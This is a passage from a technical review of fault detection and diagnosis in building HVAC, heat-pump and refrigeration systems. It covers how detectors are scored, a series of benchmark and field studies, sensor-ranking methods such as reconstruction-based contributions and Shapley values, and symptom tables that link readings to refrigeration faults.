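An invented example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose an engineer watches an air handler for ten days, and its cooling valve is stuck open on five of them. On each of those five days, the unit heats for six hours and cools for the other 18. A detector raises an alarm in all 30 hours of simultaneous heating and cooling, and a one-hour false alarm on each of two healthy days. Chilled-water use is more than 10% above the expected level on three of the five faulty days.

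| Definition of a fault | One sample | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: the valve is stuck | Hour | 30 of 120 (25%) | 2 of 120 (2%) | 94% |
| Condition: the valve is stuck | Day | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71% |
| Behaviour: heating and cooling together | Hour | 30 of 30 (100%) | 2 of 210 (1%) | 94% |
| Outcome: over 10% too much chilled water | Day | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 43% |

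The detector and its alarms are the same in every row. For someone who wants the valve repaired, the 25% in the first row is misleadingly low, since one alarm a day is enough. Scoring by day penalizes false alarms heavily, because one hour with a false alarm makes the whole day count as an error. In the outcome-based row, two correct warnings about a stuck valve count as false alarms because the valve wasted little water on those days. That makes sense if the operator cares only about the water bill, but not if the valve may waste far more next month.

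The definition matters especially for detectors trained on normal data, which can respond only to a change in the readings. A condition-based test scored by the hour counts an error for each hour in which a fault is present but does not change the readings, and no detector could avoid those errors.

### Three algorithms on 75 days of data

In *Building fault detection and diagnostics*, Lin, Kramer and Granderson (2020) applied the framework to two commercial tools and a set of air-handler rules that NIST had published in the early 2000s. They used a condition-based definition of a fault and treated each day as one sample. The data covered 75 days of air-handler operation in laboratories and simulations, 47 with an imposed fault and 28 without. The vendors received the readings, a system diagram and the control sequences, but were not told which faults, if any, were present. They ran their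 tools with default thresholds.

The algorithms detected faults on 70% to 94% of the faulty days. They also raised alarms on 10 to 24 of the 28 fault-free days (36% to 86%). The algorithm with the highest detection rate, 94%, also had the highest false-alarm rate, 86%. If half of all days were faulty, an alarm from it would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to only 52% (0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.86) = 0.52).

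The algorithms gave a correct diagnosis on 51% to 66% of the faulty days, under a lenient rule that accepted any list of causes containing the right one. For a leaking heating valve, one commercial tool produced three alarms with a total of twelve possible causes, including undersized coils, a fan failure and a faulty pressure sensor. This counted as correct because a leaking valve was also on the list. The other commercial tool specifically named the leaking heating valve, along with four other alarms. That answer also counted as correct, though a technician would find it much more useful than the first.

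The very high false-alarm rates are partly due to the test. Any alarm during a fault-free day made the whole day a false positive, and a vendor would normally adjust the thresholds to the building. The sample is also small. Even if the 28 days were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 24 in 28 would run from about 67% to 96%. Lin and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of the method and say that ranking products would take a larger dataset. They found no significant difference between mild and severe faults, which conflicts with Milesi-Ferretti's result, but 47 faulty days spread over many fault types could easily be too few to detect a difference.

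Even so, this is a rare test in which the people running the algorithms did not know the answers. Its results are much worse than those in most papers that introduce a new method.

### The data behind the highest scores

Published detection and false-alarm rates for chillers and air handlers vary widely. The table gives the ranges compiled in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* from a recent review and some additional studies.

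| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 11–39% | 0–5% |
| Physical or logical models | 20–100% | 0–7% |
| Logistic regression | 38–44% | 0–53% |
| Decision trees | 17–100% | 0–3% |
| Random forests | 17–100% | 0% |
| Support vector machines | 16–100% | 0–28% |
| Neural networks | 17–100% | 2–13% |
| Language models without extra training | 13–59% | 10–27% |
| Fine-tuned language models | 98–100% | 0–2% |

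Two of the ranges need correcting. The 28% for support vector machines comes from a study with 21 false alarms in 7,325 fault-free readings, which is 0.3%, so someone probably entered a percentage as a fraction. Without it, the highest figure is 20%. The 53% for logistic regression comes from a study whose model also detected 92% of the faults, but the compilation omits that figure from its recall range.

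Four machine-learning methods each had recall ranging from 16% or 17% to 100%, so the choice of method explains little of the difference. The lowest figures and some of the highest come from the same study of ASHRAE's RP-1312 air-handler data. A random forest trained on 7,200 normal examples and only five of each fault type had a recall of 17%, which rose to 98% after the researchers added artificially generated faulty examples. The compilation also mixes studies of detecting whether a fault is present with studies of identifying which fault it is, and identification is harder.

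Most of the scores near 100% come from RP-1043, RP-1312 or simulations. The support vector machine with the perfect score was tested on RP-1043, and the fine-tuned language models were tested on RP-1312 and Berkeley Lab's simulated single-duct air handler. A model can do very well on these datasets by learning the details of one machine, particularly when the training and test readings come from the same day. Scores on artificial data can also be low. In another simulation, two sets of written rules caught only 11% and 26% of faulty readings.

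The mix of healthy and faulty readings in the test data adds to the problem. In one RP-1043 study, a support vector machine trained on a small sample detected 99% of 11,200 faulty readings and raised false alarms on 12% of 400 healthy ones. Its precision was above 99%, because 97% of the test readings were faulty. At a plant where 2% of readings were faulty, the same detector would have a precision of about 14%.

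Two studies in the compilation used data from working buildings. At the University of Texas at Austin, a decision tree detected 99% of the readings with a chilled-water leak in an air handler, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. This is a strong result, but for only one kind of fault. In the other study, a decision tree for a chiller had a recall of 76% and only 32 false alarms in about 83,000 readings. But it predicted the building system's own alarms, so these figures do not measure how many faults it would find.

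### From the laboratory to the field

In *Real-world application of machine-learning-based fault detection trained with experimental data*, Bode, Thul and colleagues (2020) trained fault detectors on NIST's laboratory measurements from a specially equipped air-to-water heat pump with typical faults, then applied them to a heat pump system in a real building. The detectors did very well on the NIST data and poorly on the building's. The researchers concluded that the two settings differed too much for a simple transfer, and that collecting more data would not help unless someone also labelled the faults and made sure the data were complete.

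That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were applied to the new site without any adaptation. Earlier studies had already tested in both the laboratory and the field. *A robust fault detection and diagnosis strategy for centrifugal chillers* (2006) used laboratory data from RP-1043 and data from a chiller in a real building, and *Lab and Field Evaluation of Fault Detection and Diagnostics* (Wang, Gorbounov and colleagues, 2016) covered rooftop units in both settings. Bode and colleagues showed that success in the laboratory does not predict success in the field.

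Roelofs and colleagues review later work on district heating, which has had mixed results. One team trained models on simulated faults and reported encouraging but preliminary results on a small amount of real data. The models detected faults that reduced overall efficiency but had trouble detecting heat losses. Another team built a laboratory substation, connected it to a climate chamber, imposed five types of fault and checked the set-up against two real substations. Detection worked best with readings every five minutes, and diagnosis with readings every minute. The interval between readings could matter for cooling too, because many building systems save a reading only every 15 minutes.

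A third team tried to generate artificial fault data from a large private collection of real, reviewed cases. The artificial data was not reliable enough to train a detector, partly because faults of the same type varied widely and each type had few examples. Because real faults vary this much, a handful of laboratory faults will probably not represent them well either.

### Two heat-pump tests from 2026

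Two recent studies use no laboratory training data. Sawant and v. Bülow (2026), in *Prototype of a Commissioning-Friendly Fault Detection Tool for Residential Heat Pumps*, designed a detector that can start working after only three fault-free days. A regression model predicts the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump from its earlier values, the outdoor temperature and whether the heat pump is on. Each day, the detector calculates the largest error, the typical error, and the correlation between the predicted and measured temperatures, and it reports a fault if any of the three crosses its threshold. It adds days without an alarm to its training data.

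Sawant and v. Bülow tested fault detection on 12 synthetic datasets derived from real recordings, although their abstract describes the data as coming from 12 real heat pumps. The recordings came from a British field trial of about 700 heat pumps and had no fault labels, so they generated artificial temperature series that resembled the recordings and added two faults. In one, the compressor switches on and off too often. In the other, the water stays at about 50 °C whatever the weather, as it might with a wrong controller setting.

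In the dataset that the paper describes in detail, the detector caught all four faulty days and flagged three of the nine healthy ones. Across the 12 datasets, it caught every faulty day in eight and missed one in each of the other four, and it flagged an average of 3.9 healthy days per dataset. If every dataset had four faulty and nine healthy test days, recall was 92%, the false-alarm rate was 43%, and just over half of all alarms were false. Sawant and v. Bülow consider this acceptable just after installation, when a missed fault could waste energy for years. They attribute the false alarms mainly to hot-water production and changes of operating mode.

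Three days of data are very little for setting a threshold, especially if they contain no change of mode. A bigger concern is that wrong controller settings often date from installation, and the detector would then learn them as normal. In the test, the heating fault began only after the three reference days.

Leroy Roger, de Rautlin de la Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-benchmarking-based fault detection in a residential geothermal heat-pump fleet*, avoided this difficulty by comparing heat pumps with one another. They analysed up to a year of data from 199 home heat pumps from one French manufacturer and calculated four yearly averages for each: starts per day, length of each run, starts per minute of operation, and heat output as a share of the maximum possible. They then applied five standard outlier-detection algorithms, which together flagged 13 heat pumps. All five algorithms flagged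 five of these.

The researchers examined the operating data of those five and judged three faulty. One had started 43 times in a day and another 36 times, never running for more than about five minutes. The third ran for long periods but barely warmed the house, which suggested it was too small. Of the other two, one had unusual temperatures that the occupants might have caused. The other had large gaps in its data, and most of its readings came from 20 cold days in December, so its heavy use was to be expected.

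The paper calls the three faults confirmed but does not report that anyone inspected the heat pumps. The researchers confirmed the faults using the same data that had made the heat pumps outliers, which is weaker evidence than a technician's visit. Even if all three faults are real, precision is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Recall is unknown because the researchers did not examine the heat pumps that no algorithm had flagged. They cite a study of 1,023 heat pumps that found 7.5% to be the wrong size. At that rate, about 15 of the 199 heat pumps in this test would be the wrong size, and the method pointed to one.

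These two studies dealt with frequent starts, a wrong water temperature and an undersized unit, which depend more on the controls and the building than on the refrigerant circuit. Neither tested refrigerant leaks or fouled heat exchangers, which have broadly similar effects in heat pumps and chillers because both use the same vapour-compression circuit. Each heat pump in the French study had one compressor, but a supermarket plant has several that switch on and off in turn, so frequent starts by one of them may be harmless.

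The methods may carry over better than the scores. A cold store has its own short disturbances, such as defrosting and deliveries, which would probably cause false alarms in a detector trained on three days of data. Comparing similar units could work well for a chain with hundreds of display cabinets. It could reveal a cabinet that had been faulty since installation, but would miss a mistake the installer had made in every cabinet. It would be less useful for a building with two chillers.

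### What inspectors found on two roofs

An inspection can reveal faults that do not appear in the monitoring data. Ebrahimifakhar and colleagues inspected two shops with 49 rooftop units and found stuck or disabled economiser dampers, sensors that were disconnected or had drifted, loose fan belts, and non-condensable gas in the refrigerant. Checking for the gas or a loose belt generally requires hands-on work, and the usual temperature readings may show either fault only as a slight loss of performance. The monitoring tool had no check for some of the faults present, so a test that used only the tool's own list of faults would have left them out.

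The tool listed 27 non-existent carbon dioxide sensors as faulty, probably because it was wrongly set up to expect them and treated the missing values as a fault. Outside the laboratory, precision can depend heavily on what counts as one sample. Suppose the tool had also reported 40 real faults. Its precision would be 60% (40 out of 67) if each sensor counted separately, but 98% (40 out of 41) if the 27 reports counted as one set-up error. The second figure better reflects the work involved, since one correction to the settings would remove all 27 reports.

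A technician who inspects the equipment on one day may miss a fault that appears only in hot weather. Inspections are also expensive, which limits how much equipment a study can cover.

### Turning service records into labels

Service records are a cheaper source of confirmed faults. Roelofs and colleagues turned the records of 93 district-heating substations into a public test set. They kept an incident report only if someone had confirmed and corrected the fault and at least two weeks of readings preceded the report. This left 73 faults, from wrong controller settings to broken parts. For each one they recorded the customer's complaint and, where possible, the cause and the time when the readings first looked abnormal.

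The researchers also rated how well the existing sensors could reveal each fault before it caused trouble. They rated 50 faults high and 16 low, and could not rate the other seven. These ratings separate a detector's mistakes from faults that no detector could have found with those sensors. Some reports were vague, and the researchers describe their labels and ratings as expert estimates. For comparison, they selected 65 periods with no reported fault or maintenance, drawn from all seasons.

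Before testing their own detector, they removed faults with less than 14 days of normal training data and faults that it could not reasonably predict, such as repeat reports and problems inside the customer's heating system, where there were no sensors. That left 55 faults. Each test covered seven days, usually those just before the customer's report, and the detector passed if its alarm counter reached the threshold in that time. Counting each fault once avoids treating thousands of readings from it as separate successes.

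The version they considered best, an autoencoder that also used the hour and the day of the week, detected 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, on average 3.9 days earlier. Its precision was 92%. These figures correspond to about 33 detected faults and three false alarms in the 65 normal weeks. The researchers warn that precision would be lower in practice because faults are much rarer than in their test.

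A rough calculation puts this lower precision at about 28%. Three false alarms in 65 weeks is a rate of 4.6% per week, or about 2.3 false alarms per substation per year, while 1.5 incidents a year at 60% recall would give about 0.9 correct alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the weekly false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so precision could be between 12% and 65%. These estimates may still be optimistic, because the researchers had too few faults to set some aside and tuned the detector on the same events they used to test it.

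A supermarket chain could build a similar test set from call-outs for warm cabinets and failed compressors. It could also use its records of refrigerant top-ups, which would add leaks that had not yet warmed any food. Each record gives the date and the amount added, which roughly indicates the leak's severity, but the chain would still have to estimate from the readings when the leak began.

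## Tracing an alarm to the affected sensors

An alarm based on the total reconstruction error shows that a plant is running unusually, but not where the problem is. Many detectors therefore split the error by sensor and list the sensors with the largest shares. This gives a technician somewhere to start in a plant with several hundred sensors. But the sensor at the top of the list can be working properly, even when only one sensor has failed.

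### Ranking sensors by their error

For each signal, Holly and colleagues calculate an individual reconstruction error over a window of w = 10 minutes:

RE_ind = (1/w) × Σ (xₖ − x′ₖ)², summed over k = 1, …, w.

Here xₖ is the scaled reading in minute k and x′ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The total error is the average of these errors over all 37 signals. If every signal had the same error, each would account for 2.7% of the total.

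The ranking algorithm has four steps.

1. Compare the total error with the threshold, and return an empty list if it is not exceeded.
2. Otherwise, calculate the individual error of every signal.
3. Add the signal with the largest error to the list, then set its error to zero so that it cannot come up again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list contains m signals.

This is the same as sorting the signals by error and keeping the top m. The engineer chooses m in advance, so the list has the same length whether a fault affects one sensor or twenty.

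Some newer detectors still work this way. The detector in *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) combines prediction and reconstruction errors into a score for each variable, averages the scores to decide whether to raise an alarm, and labels the highest-scoring variables as root causes. "Root cause" is too strong a term, since a high score shows only that the model predicted or reconstructed that variable poorly.

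### Sensor 14

Holly and colleagues break down the error by sensor for one ten-minute sample from each of the plant's two anomalies. Sensor 14 had by far the largest error in both samples. Their data are anonymised, so they call the component it belongs to "component 1".

| Share of total error | Dataset 8 | Dataset 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 14 | 48.86% | 32.22% |
| Other listed sensors on component 1 | 8.91% (one sensor) | 42.31% (five sensors) |
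| Listed sensors on other components | 21.27% (two sensors) | 16.93% (four sensors) |
| All remaining signals | 20.96% | 8.54% |

They conclude that the method highlighted the most affected component very consistently. Consistency matters because a technician couldn't use a ranking that changed every ten minutes. But a method can be consistently wrong, and sensor 14 might rank first twice for several reasons other than being near the fault.

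The two autoencoders behind these results shared eight of their nine training datasets, so they probably had many of the same weaknesses. Sensor 14 may simply be hard to reconstruct. The paper does not report the sensor's share of the error in healthy periods, which would help to settle this. Component 1 also has at least seven of the plant's 34 sensors, so a randomly chosen sensor would belong to it at least a fifth of the time.

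One of the listed signals, "sensor 36", accounted for 9% of the error in dataset 8, but the plant has only 34 sensors. If the researchers numbered the three time signals last, sensor 36 is a time signal, which cannot be the site of a refrigeration fault.

A repair record naming the failed part would test whether the ranking was correct, but Holly and colleagues do not report one.

### How a fault spreads error to healthy sensors

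An autoencoder compresses all its inputs together, so one false reading can change the reconstructed value of every sensor. Process engineers call this effect smearing. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) warns that it makes root causes hard to identify without an expert. Smearing is easy to calculate when the model is principal component analysis (PCA).

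Suppose three sensors rise and fall together, and the first normally swings about three times as far as the other two. A PCA model that keeps one component describes this pattern with three loadings, about 0.9, 0.3 and 0.316. Then the first sensor develops an error of 1 while the other two stay at their normal averages, which count as 0. To reconstruct the readings, the model multiplies each one by its loading, adds the results to get 0.9, and multiplies that sum by each loading.

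| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.284 |
| Residual | 0.19 | −0.27 | −0.284 |
| Squared residual | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Share of error | 19% | 38% | 43% |

The faulty sensor ranks last. It has the largest loading, so the reconstruction largely follows its false reading, and the two healthy sensors then seem too low. A larger fault would not correct the ranking, because an error of 10 instead of 1 would make every squared residual 100 times larger and leave the shares unchanged. Sensor 3, which is healthy, would therefore rank first in every such alarm.

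Dividing each sensor's readings by their normal spread would fix this example. All three loadings would be 0.577, and the faulty sensor would have the largest share, at 67%, compared with 17% for each of the other two. Holly and colleagues instead scaled each signal by its range, which gives more influence to signals that constantly swing across their range than to signals that seldom move.

Scaling does not always solve the problem, however. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) gives an example in which PCA keeps two components for three variables. This leaves only one direction for the residuals, so each sensor's share of the error is the same whichever sensor fails. If that direction has entries of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, the first sensor always gets 64% of the error, the second 25% and the third 11%.

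### Correcting one sensor at a time

Alcala and Qin proposed a different measure, the reconstruction-based contribution. It is the amount by which the total error would fall if one sensor's reading were replaced with the value that best fits the others. For a model with one component, this is

RBCᵢ = rᵢ² ÷ (1 − pᵢ²),

where rᵢ is the sensor's residual and pᵢ its loading. In the three-sensor example, correcting sensor 1 removes all of the error, while correcting sensor 2 removes 42% and correcting sensor 3 removes 47%. The faulty sensor now comes first, although the healthy ones still have substantial contributions.

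Alcala and Qin proved that a single faulty sensor always has a contribution at least as large as any other sensor's, provided the fault is large enough for normal variation to be negligible. Other sensors can still tie with it. In their example with two components, all three sensors tie, so the method cannot identify the faulty one.

They also simulated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six variables. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the plain shares identified the right variable in 78.3% and reconstruction-based contributions in 90.9%. For the same faults, switching to a score that also measures movement along the retained components raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.9%. Changing the score therefore improved accuracy more than changing the contribution method.

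The guarantee does not cover two simultaneous faults. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues simulated pairs of faulty sensors in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013) and found that plain shares of the squared error were correct in at most 7% of cases. Choosing the sensors furthest from their normal averages worked better overall than any of the three contribution methods they tested. They recommend using all the variables together to detect a fault but individual readings to locate it, unless the components have a clear physical meaning.

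In a cooling plant, an engineer following that advice would have to compare each reading with its normal value at a similar load and outdoor temperature, because a condenser-water sensor with a 2 °C error may still read well within its annual range.

Autoencoders complicate tracing further because they are nonlinear. *ABIGX* (2023) notes that most attempts to extend reconstruction-based contributions to nonlinear models consider each variable independently and give less attention to the connections between variables, which could be a significant problem.

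### A scored test on aircraft sensors

*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) is one of the clearer tests on real measurements, recorded from 18 sensors on a light aircraft. The researchers built their models from five flights, then tested them on four others after adding a constant error to the airspeed readings. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the airspeed sensor as faulty, using the squared error. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

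| Error added | Plain shares | Reconstruction-based | Reconstruction-based, with the last second of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 30% | 22% | 43% |
| 2 m/s | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| 3 m/s | 34% | 90% | 97% |

The plain shares hardly improved as the fault grew, much as in the three-sensor example. Reconstruction-based contributions improved greatly, but did worse than plain shares for the smallest fault, when the model's own errors were about as large as the fault. This weakness matters for early warning because a drifting sensor starts with a small error.

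Cartocci and colleagues also combined successive rankings. Every tenth of a second, the top-ranked sensor gained 0.01 points and the others lost 0.005, and a sensor counted as faulty once it reached 0.2 points. With their best method, this raised the share of correct results from about 67% to 94% for an airspeed error of 0.75 m/s. The filter removes occasional mistakes, but even a healthy sensor will tend to gain points if it ranks first more than a third of the time. The published results cover only the airspeed sensor and assume that the detector picks up the fault immediately.

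### Predicting each sensor from the others

The regression detector of Dietz and colleagues estimates each variable without using its own readings, so a faulty sensor cannot bias its own prediction towards the false value. In the three-sensor example, predicting each reading from the other two with the same PCA model gives residuals of 1 for the faulty sensor and −0.30 and −0.32 for the others, so the faulty sensor accounts for 84% of the squared error.

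The healthy sensors still have some error because the false reading is an input to their predictions. The effect can be worse in practice if a model relies heavily on one sensor, such as an outdoor thermometer that affects the predictions for every valve and temperature.

Dietz and colleagues tested their detector on a simulated air handler with three faults: a stuck heating valve, an offset in the extract-air temperature sensor, and a stopped heat-recovery wheel. The detector caught 86% of the faulty readings, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. They did not measure how well the residuals located the faults, and left that for later work.

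### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to sensors, they average how much the anomaly score changes when one sensor joins each possible group of the others. With two sensors, the first sensor's value is

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v is the anomaly score calculated from the sensors in brackets. The number of groups doubles with each added sensor. The refrigeration plant's 34 sensors form about 17 billion groups, so practical tools use approximations.

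Shapley values can also spread one sensor's error to a healthy sensor. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error only to the second. Their test declared a sensor faulty if its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As the error grew, the probability of declaring the healthy sensor faulty approached 100%. A test based only on v(1), the term calculated from the first sensor alone, avoided this problem.

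The result is less of a problem for ranking sensors by Shapley value than for flagging every sensor above a fixed limit. In the same set-up, if the first sensor is at its average and the second is off by f standard deviations, their Shapley values grow as 0.44f² and 0.94f². The faulty sensor still ranks first, but both sensors would exceed any fixed limit if the fault were large enough.

A follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026), used the best possible scores, which require knowing how faulty readings are distributed. For a constant error in one of two strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test was better when the correlation was positive, and the one-sensor test was better when it was negative. If the sensors are independent, the two tests are identical, so the Shapley test's extra computation gains nothing. A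 plant without labelled faults would lack the information to calculate these scores.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a sensor's values with values from neighbouring windows, leaves the other readings unchanged, and measures how far the anomaly score falls. Replacing short segments also helps show when the sensor began to deviate. But the score will change little if a slow fault is already present in the neighbouring windows.

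### Three confirmed faults in heating substations

There seems to be no published test that scores sensor rankings against confirmed faults in working chillers or refrigeration plants. The closest recent evidence is from the district-heating substations of Roelofs and colleagues, who used a method called ARCANA. It looks for a correction to the readings that lets the autoencoder reconstruct them well, while keeping the correction small and limited to a few signals. It minimises

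0.2 × ½ ‖x_c − AE(x_c)‖² + 0.8 × Σ|x_c − x|,

where x is the original set of readings, x_c the corrected set and AE(x_c) its reconstruction. The average size of each signal's correction determines its rank, and the operator sees the top three.

The method assumes that faults disturb only a few signals, and even when they do, the smallest correction can be wrong. In the three-sensor example, lowering the faulty reading by 1 would restore the normal pattern, but so would raising the healthy readings by 0.33 and 0.35, a smaller total of 0.68. For a large enough fault, the method would identify the two healthy sensors as faulty. Roelofs and colleagues scaled each signal by its standard deviation, which would prevent this mistake.

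They illustrate the method with three faults that service staff had confirmed:

- A customer had no hot water because someone had left the controller in night mode. The top-ranked signal was the hot-water temperature setpoint, which had dropped to 10 °C and returned to 65 °C after the reset.
- A pressure regulator was defective. The top-ranked signal was the flow from the heating network, which kept falling to almost zero.
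- A pump that charged a storage tank was failing. The tank's upper temperature accounted for 55% of the total, a valve setpoint for 15% and the flow from the network for 12%.

All three lists would have helped a technician. In the third case, though, the top-ranked thermometer was working correctly, and the valve was probably opening because the controller was compensating for the weak pump. The ranking showed the fault's effects, so someone who knew the system had to trace them back to the pump. The researchers chose these examples and give no localisation score for the other faults.

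### Telling a broken sensor from a broken machine

A faulty sensor and a faulty machine can produce the same reading. *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* lists two typical air-handler faults: a damper stuck at 20% open and a temperature sensor that reads 5 °F (2.8 °C) too high. The table shows the mixed-air temperature that the control system would record if the return air were at 24 °C, the outdoor air were at 10 °C, and the share of outdoor air equaled the damper opening.

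| Damper command | No fault | Sensor reads 2.8 °C high | Damper stuck at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to outdoor air | 24.0 °C | 26.8 °C | 21.2 °C |
| 40% open | 18.4 °C | 21.2 °C | 21.2 °C |
| Fully open | 10.0 °C | 12.8 °C | 21.2 °C |

The two faults look identical at 40% open, so no way of dividing up the error could separate them from that reading alone. Commanding the damper to other positions would separate them, because the biased sensor would still read 2.8 °C too high at every position, while the stuck damper would leave the temperature unchanged. The differences would be less exact in practice because real dampers leak and air mixes unevenly. Measuring the damper's actual position, or adding a second thermometer in the mixed air, would separate the faults without interrupting normal control.

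In a chiller, an energy balance can do a similar job. The heat rejected by the condenser should roughly equal the heat absorbed in the evaporator plus the compressor's power. Suppose a chiller absorbs 300 kW and uses 60 kW, so it rejects 360 kW. If the condenser becomes fouled and power use rises to 70 kW, heat rejection rises to 370 kW and the balance still holds. If instead the sensor for water leaving the condenser reads 1 °C too high when the true temperature rise is 5 °C, the calculated heat rejection is 432 kW, which is 72 kW too high.

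This check requires compressor power, water flow and the temperatures on both sides of the chiller. If the balance fails, at least one measurement is wrong, but finding which may require a reference thermometer or flow meter. Motor current, measured flow and actual valve position are more informative about pumps and valves than the controller's commands. In the heating substation, measuring the charging flow directly could have shown that the pump was delivering too little water, and a second thermometer in the tank would have confirmed that the first was right.

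## Look-up tables that link symptoms to causes

A technician with a list of suspect sensors still has to work out what is wrong. Look-up tables can help without any labelled examples of faults, because experts write down in advance which readings point to which causes. A sensor table assigns each sensor to a component and a type of failure. A symptom table lists which readings each fault should raise, lower or leave unchanged, so it can separate faults that push the same reading in opposite directions.

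### From physics to a symptom table

Grimmelius, Klein Woud and Been published an early symptom table for refrigeration plants in 1995. They used regression to estimate what each reading would be in a healthy plant, then scored how well the deviations matched the pattern for each fault. In 1997, Rossi and Braun applied the idea to a rooftop air conditioner, using a table of five faults and seven temperatures. In the table, ↑ means higher than expected for the operating conditions and ↓ means lower.

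| Fault | Evaporating temperature | Superheat | Condensing temperature | Subcooling | Compressor discharge temperature | Air temperature rise across condenser | Air temperature drop across evaporator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant leak | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| Leaking compressor valve | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| Restricted liquid line | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ |
| Fouled condenser | ↑ | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ |
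| Fouled evaporator | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ |

The signs follow from how the circuit works when the expansion device has a fixed opening:

- **Refrigerant leak:** The evaporator runs partly dry, so its pressure and boiling temperature fall, and the vapour has more surface on which to warm up. This hotter vapour also leaves the compressor hotter. The condenser has less heat to reject and holds less liquid, which lowers the condensing temperature and the subcooling.
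- **Leaking compressor valve:** Some hot gas leaks back and goes through compression again, which raises the discharge temperature. The compressor draws less vapour from the evaporator, so the pressure there rises.
- **Restricted liquid line:** The evaporator is short of refrigerant, as with a leak, but liquid backs up in the condenser and has more time to cool. Subcooling therefore rises.
- **Fouled condenser:** Dirt reduces the airflow, so the remaining air warms up more and the condensing temperature rises. The higher pressure pushes more refrigerant into the evaporator, which raises the evaporating temperature and lowers superheat.
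- **Fouled evaporator:** Less air passes over the coil, so the air cools more. Less heat reaches the refrigerant, and the other six readings fall.

The table depends on the type of expansion device. Many chillers have a valve that adjusts the refrigerant flow to keep superheat steady, so a small leak may hardly change the superheat until the valve is fully open.

Water-cooled chillers also need different rows in the table. Scale inside the condenser tubes hinders heat transfer but may barely affect the water flow, so the condensing temperature rises while the water warms by about the usual amount. Low water flow raises the condensing temperature and also makes the water warm more than usual. Reddy later evaluated diagnosis tables for large chillers using the RP-1043 laboratory data, which include both faults.

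### A worked diagnosis

The following example is invented. A small air-cooled chiller has a fixed expansion device. Its symptom table is the same as the one above, except that the chilled water's temperature drop replaces the air's. A regression model estimates each reading from the weather and load. The engineer ignores any residual smaller than 1 °C.

| Reading | Expected | Measured | Residual | Sign |
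|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporating temperature | 4.0 °C | 1.0 °C | −3.0 °C | ↓ |
| Superheat | 6.0 °C | 11.0 °C | +5.0 °C | ↑ |
| Condensing temperature | 45.0 °C | 43.0 °C | −2.0 °C | ↓ |
| Subcooling | 7.0 °C | 3.5 °C | −3.5 °C | ↓ |
| Discharge temperature | 75.0 °C | 81.0 °C | +6.0 °C | ↑ |
| Condenser air temperature rise | 10.0 °C | 8.7 °C | −1.3 °C | ↓ |
| Chilled-water temperature drop | 5.0 °C | 4.2 °C | −0.8 °C | no clear change |

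Each fault gains a point for every sign that matches its row and loses a point for every sign that contradicts it. A refrigerant leak scores 6, a restricted liquid line 4, a leaking compressor valve and a fouled evaporator 2 each, and a fouled condenser −2. A leak is the best match, so the technician can look for one before adding refrigerant.

Low refrigerant is a better match than a restricted liquid line only because of subcooling, the one sign on which their rows differ. If the chiller had no sensor on the liquid line, both faults would match all five remaining signs. The technician might then add refrigerant to a chiller that already had enough, when the problem was a clogged filter.

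Rossi and Braun estimated the probability that each residual was truly above or below zero, rather than simply labelling it up or down, and multiplied these probabilities across the readings. If the uncertainty in subcooling has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a residual of −3.5 °C makes a leak about 24 times as likely as a restricted line, while a residual of −0.5 °C makes it only 1.5 times as likely. In the second case, the system should report both faults.

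Different faults in air handlers can also cause similar symptoms. According to *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026), a duct-pressure sensor that reads too low and an outdoor-air damper stuck too far open can cause similar abnormalities in fan speed, fan power and the position of the cooling valve.

Two simultaneous faults are even harder to diagnose. In a chiller, a refrigerant leak and a fouled condenser have opposite effects on evaporating temperature, superheat, condensing temperature and the condenser's air temperature rise. If these effects cancel, the only symptoms left are low subcooling, a high discharge temperature and a small chilled-water temperature drop. Those three symptoms match a refrigerant leak, a fouled condenser and a leaking compressor valve equally well, even though the valve is healthy.

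Adding a row for every pair of faults is a poor solution, because twenty faults make 190 pairs and the pattern of symptoms for each pair depends on which fault is more severe.

### The expert table for the refrigeration plant

Holly and colleagues used a table that links sensors to causes for the last step of their method. Three maintenance experts with several years' experience made it, drawing on physical connections in the plant and on which sensors tend to go with which causes. The researchers designed the earlier steps to run automatically and to transfer to other components, but they say the table will remain specific to each component and always need manual work.

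This matters because Hauser wanted to monitor hundreds of sites. Plants of the same type could perhaps share a table, but someone would have to check that each sensor was in the same place and measured the same thing at every plant.

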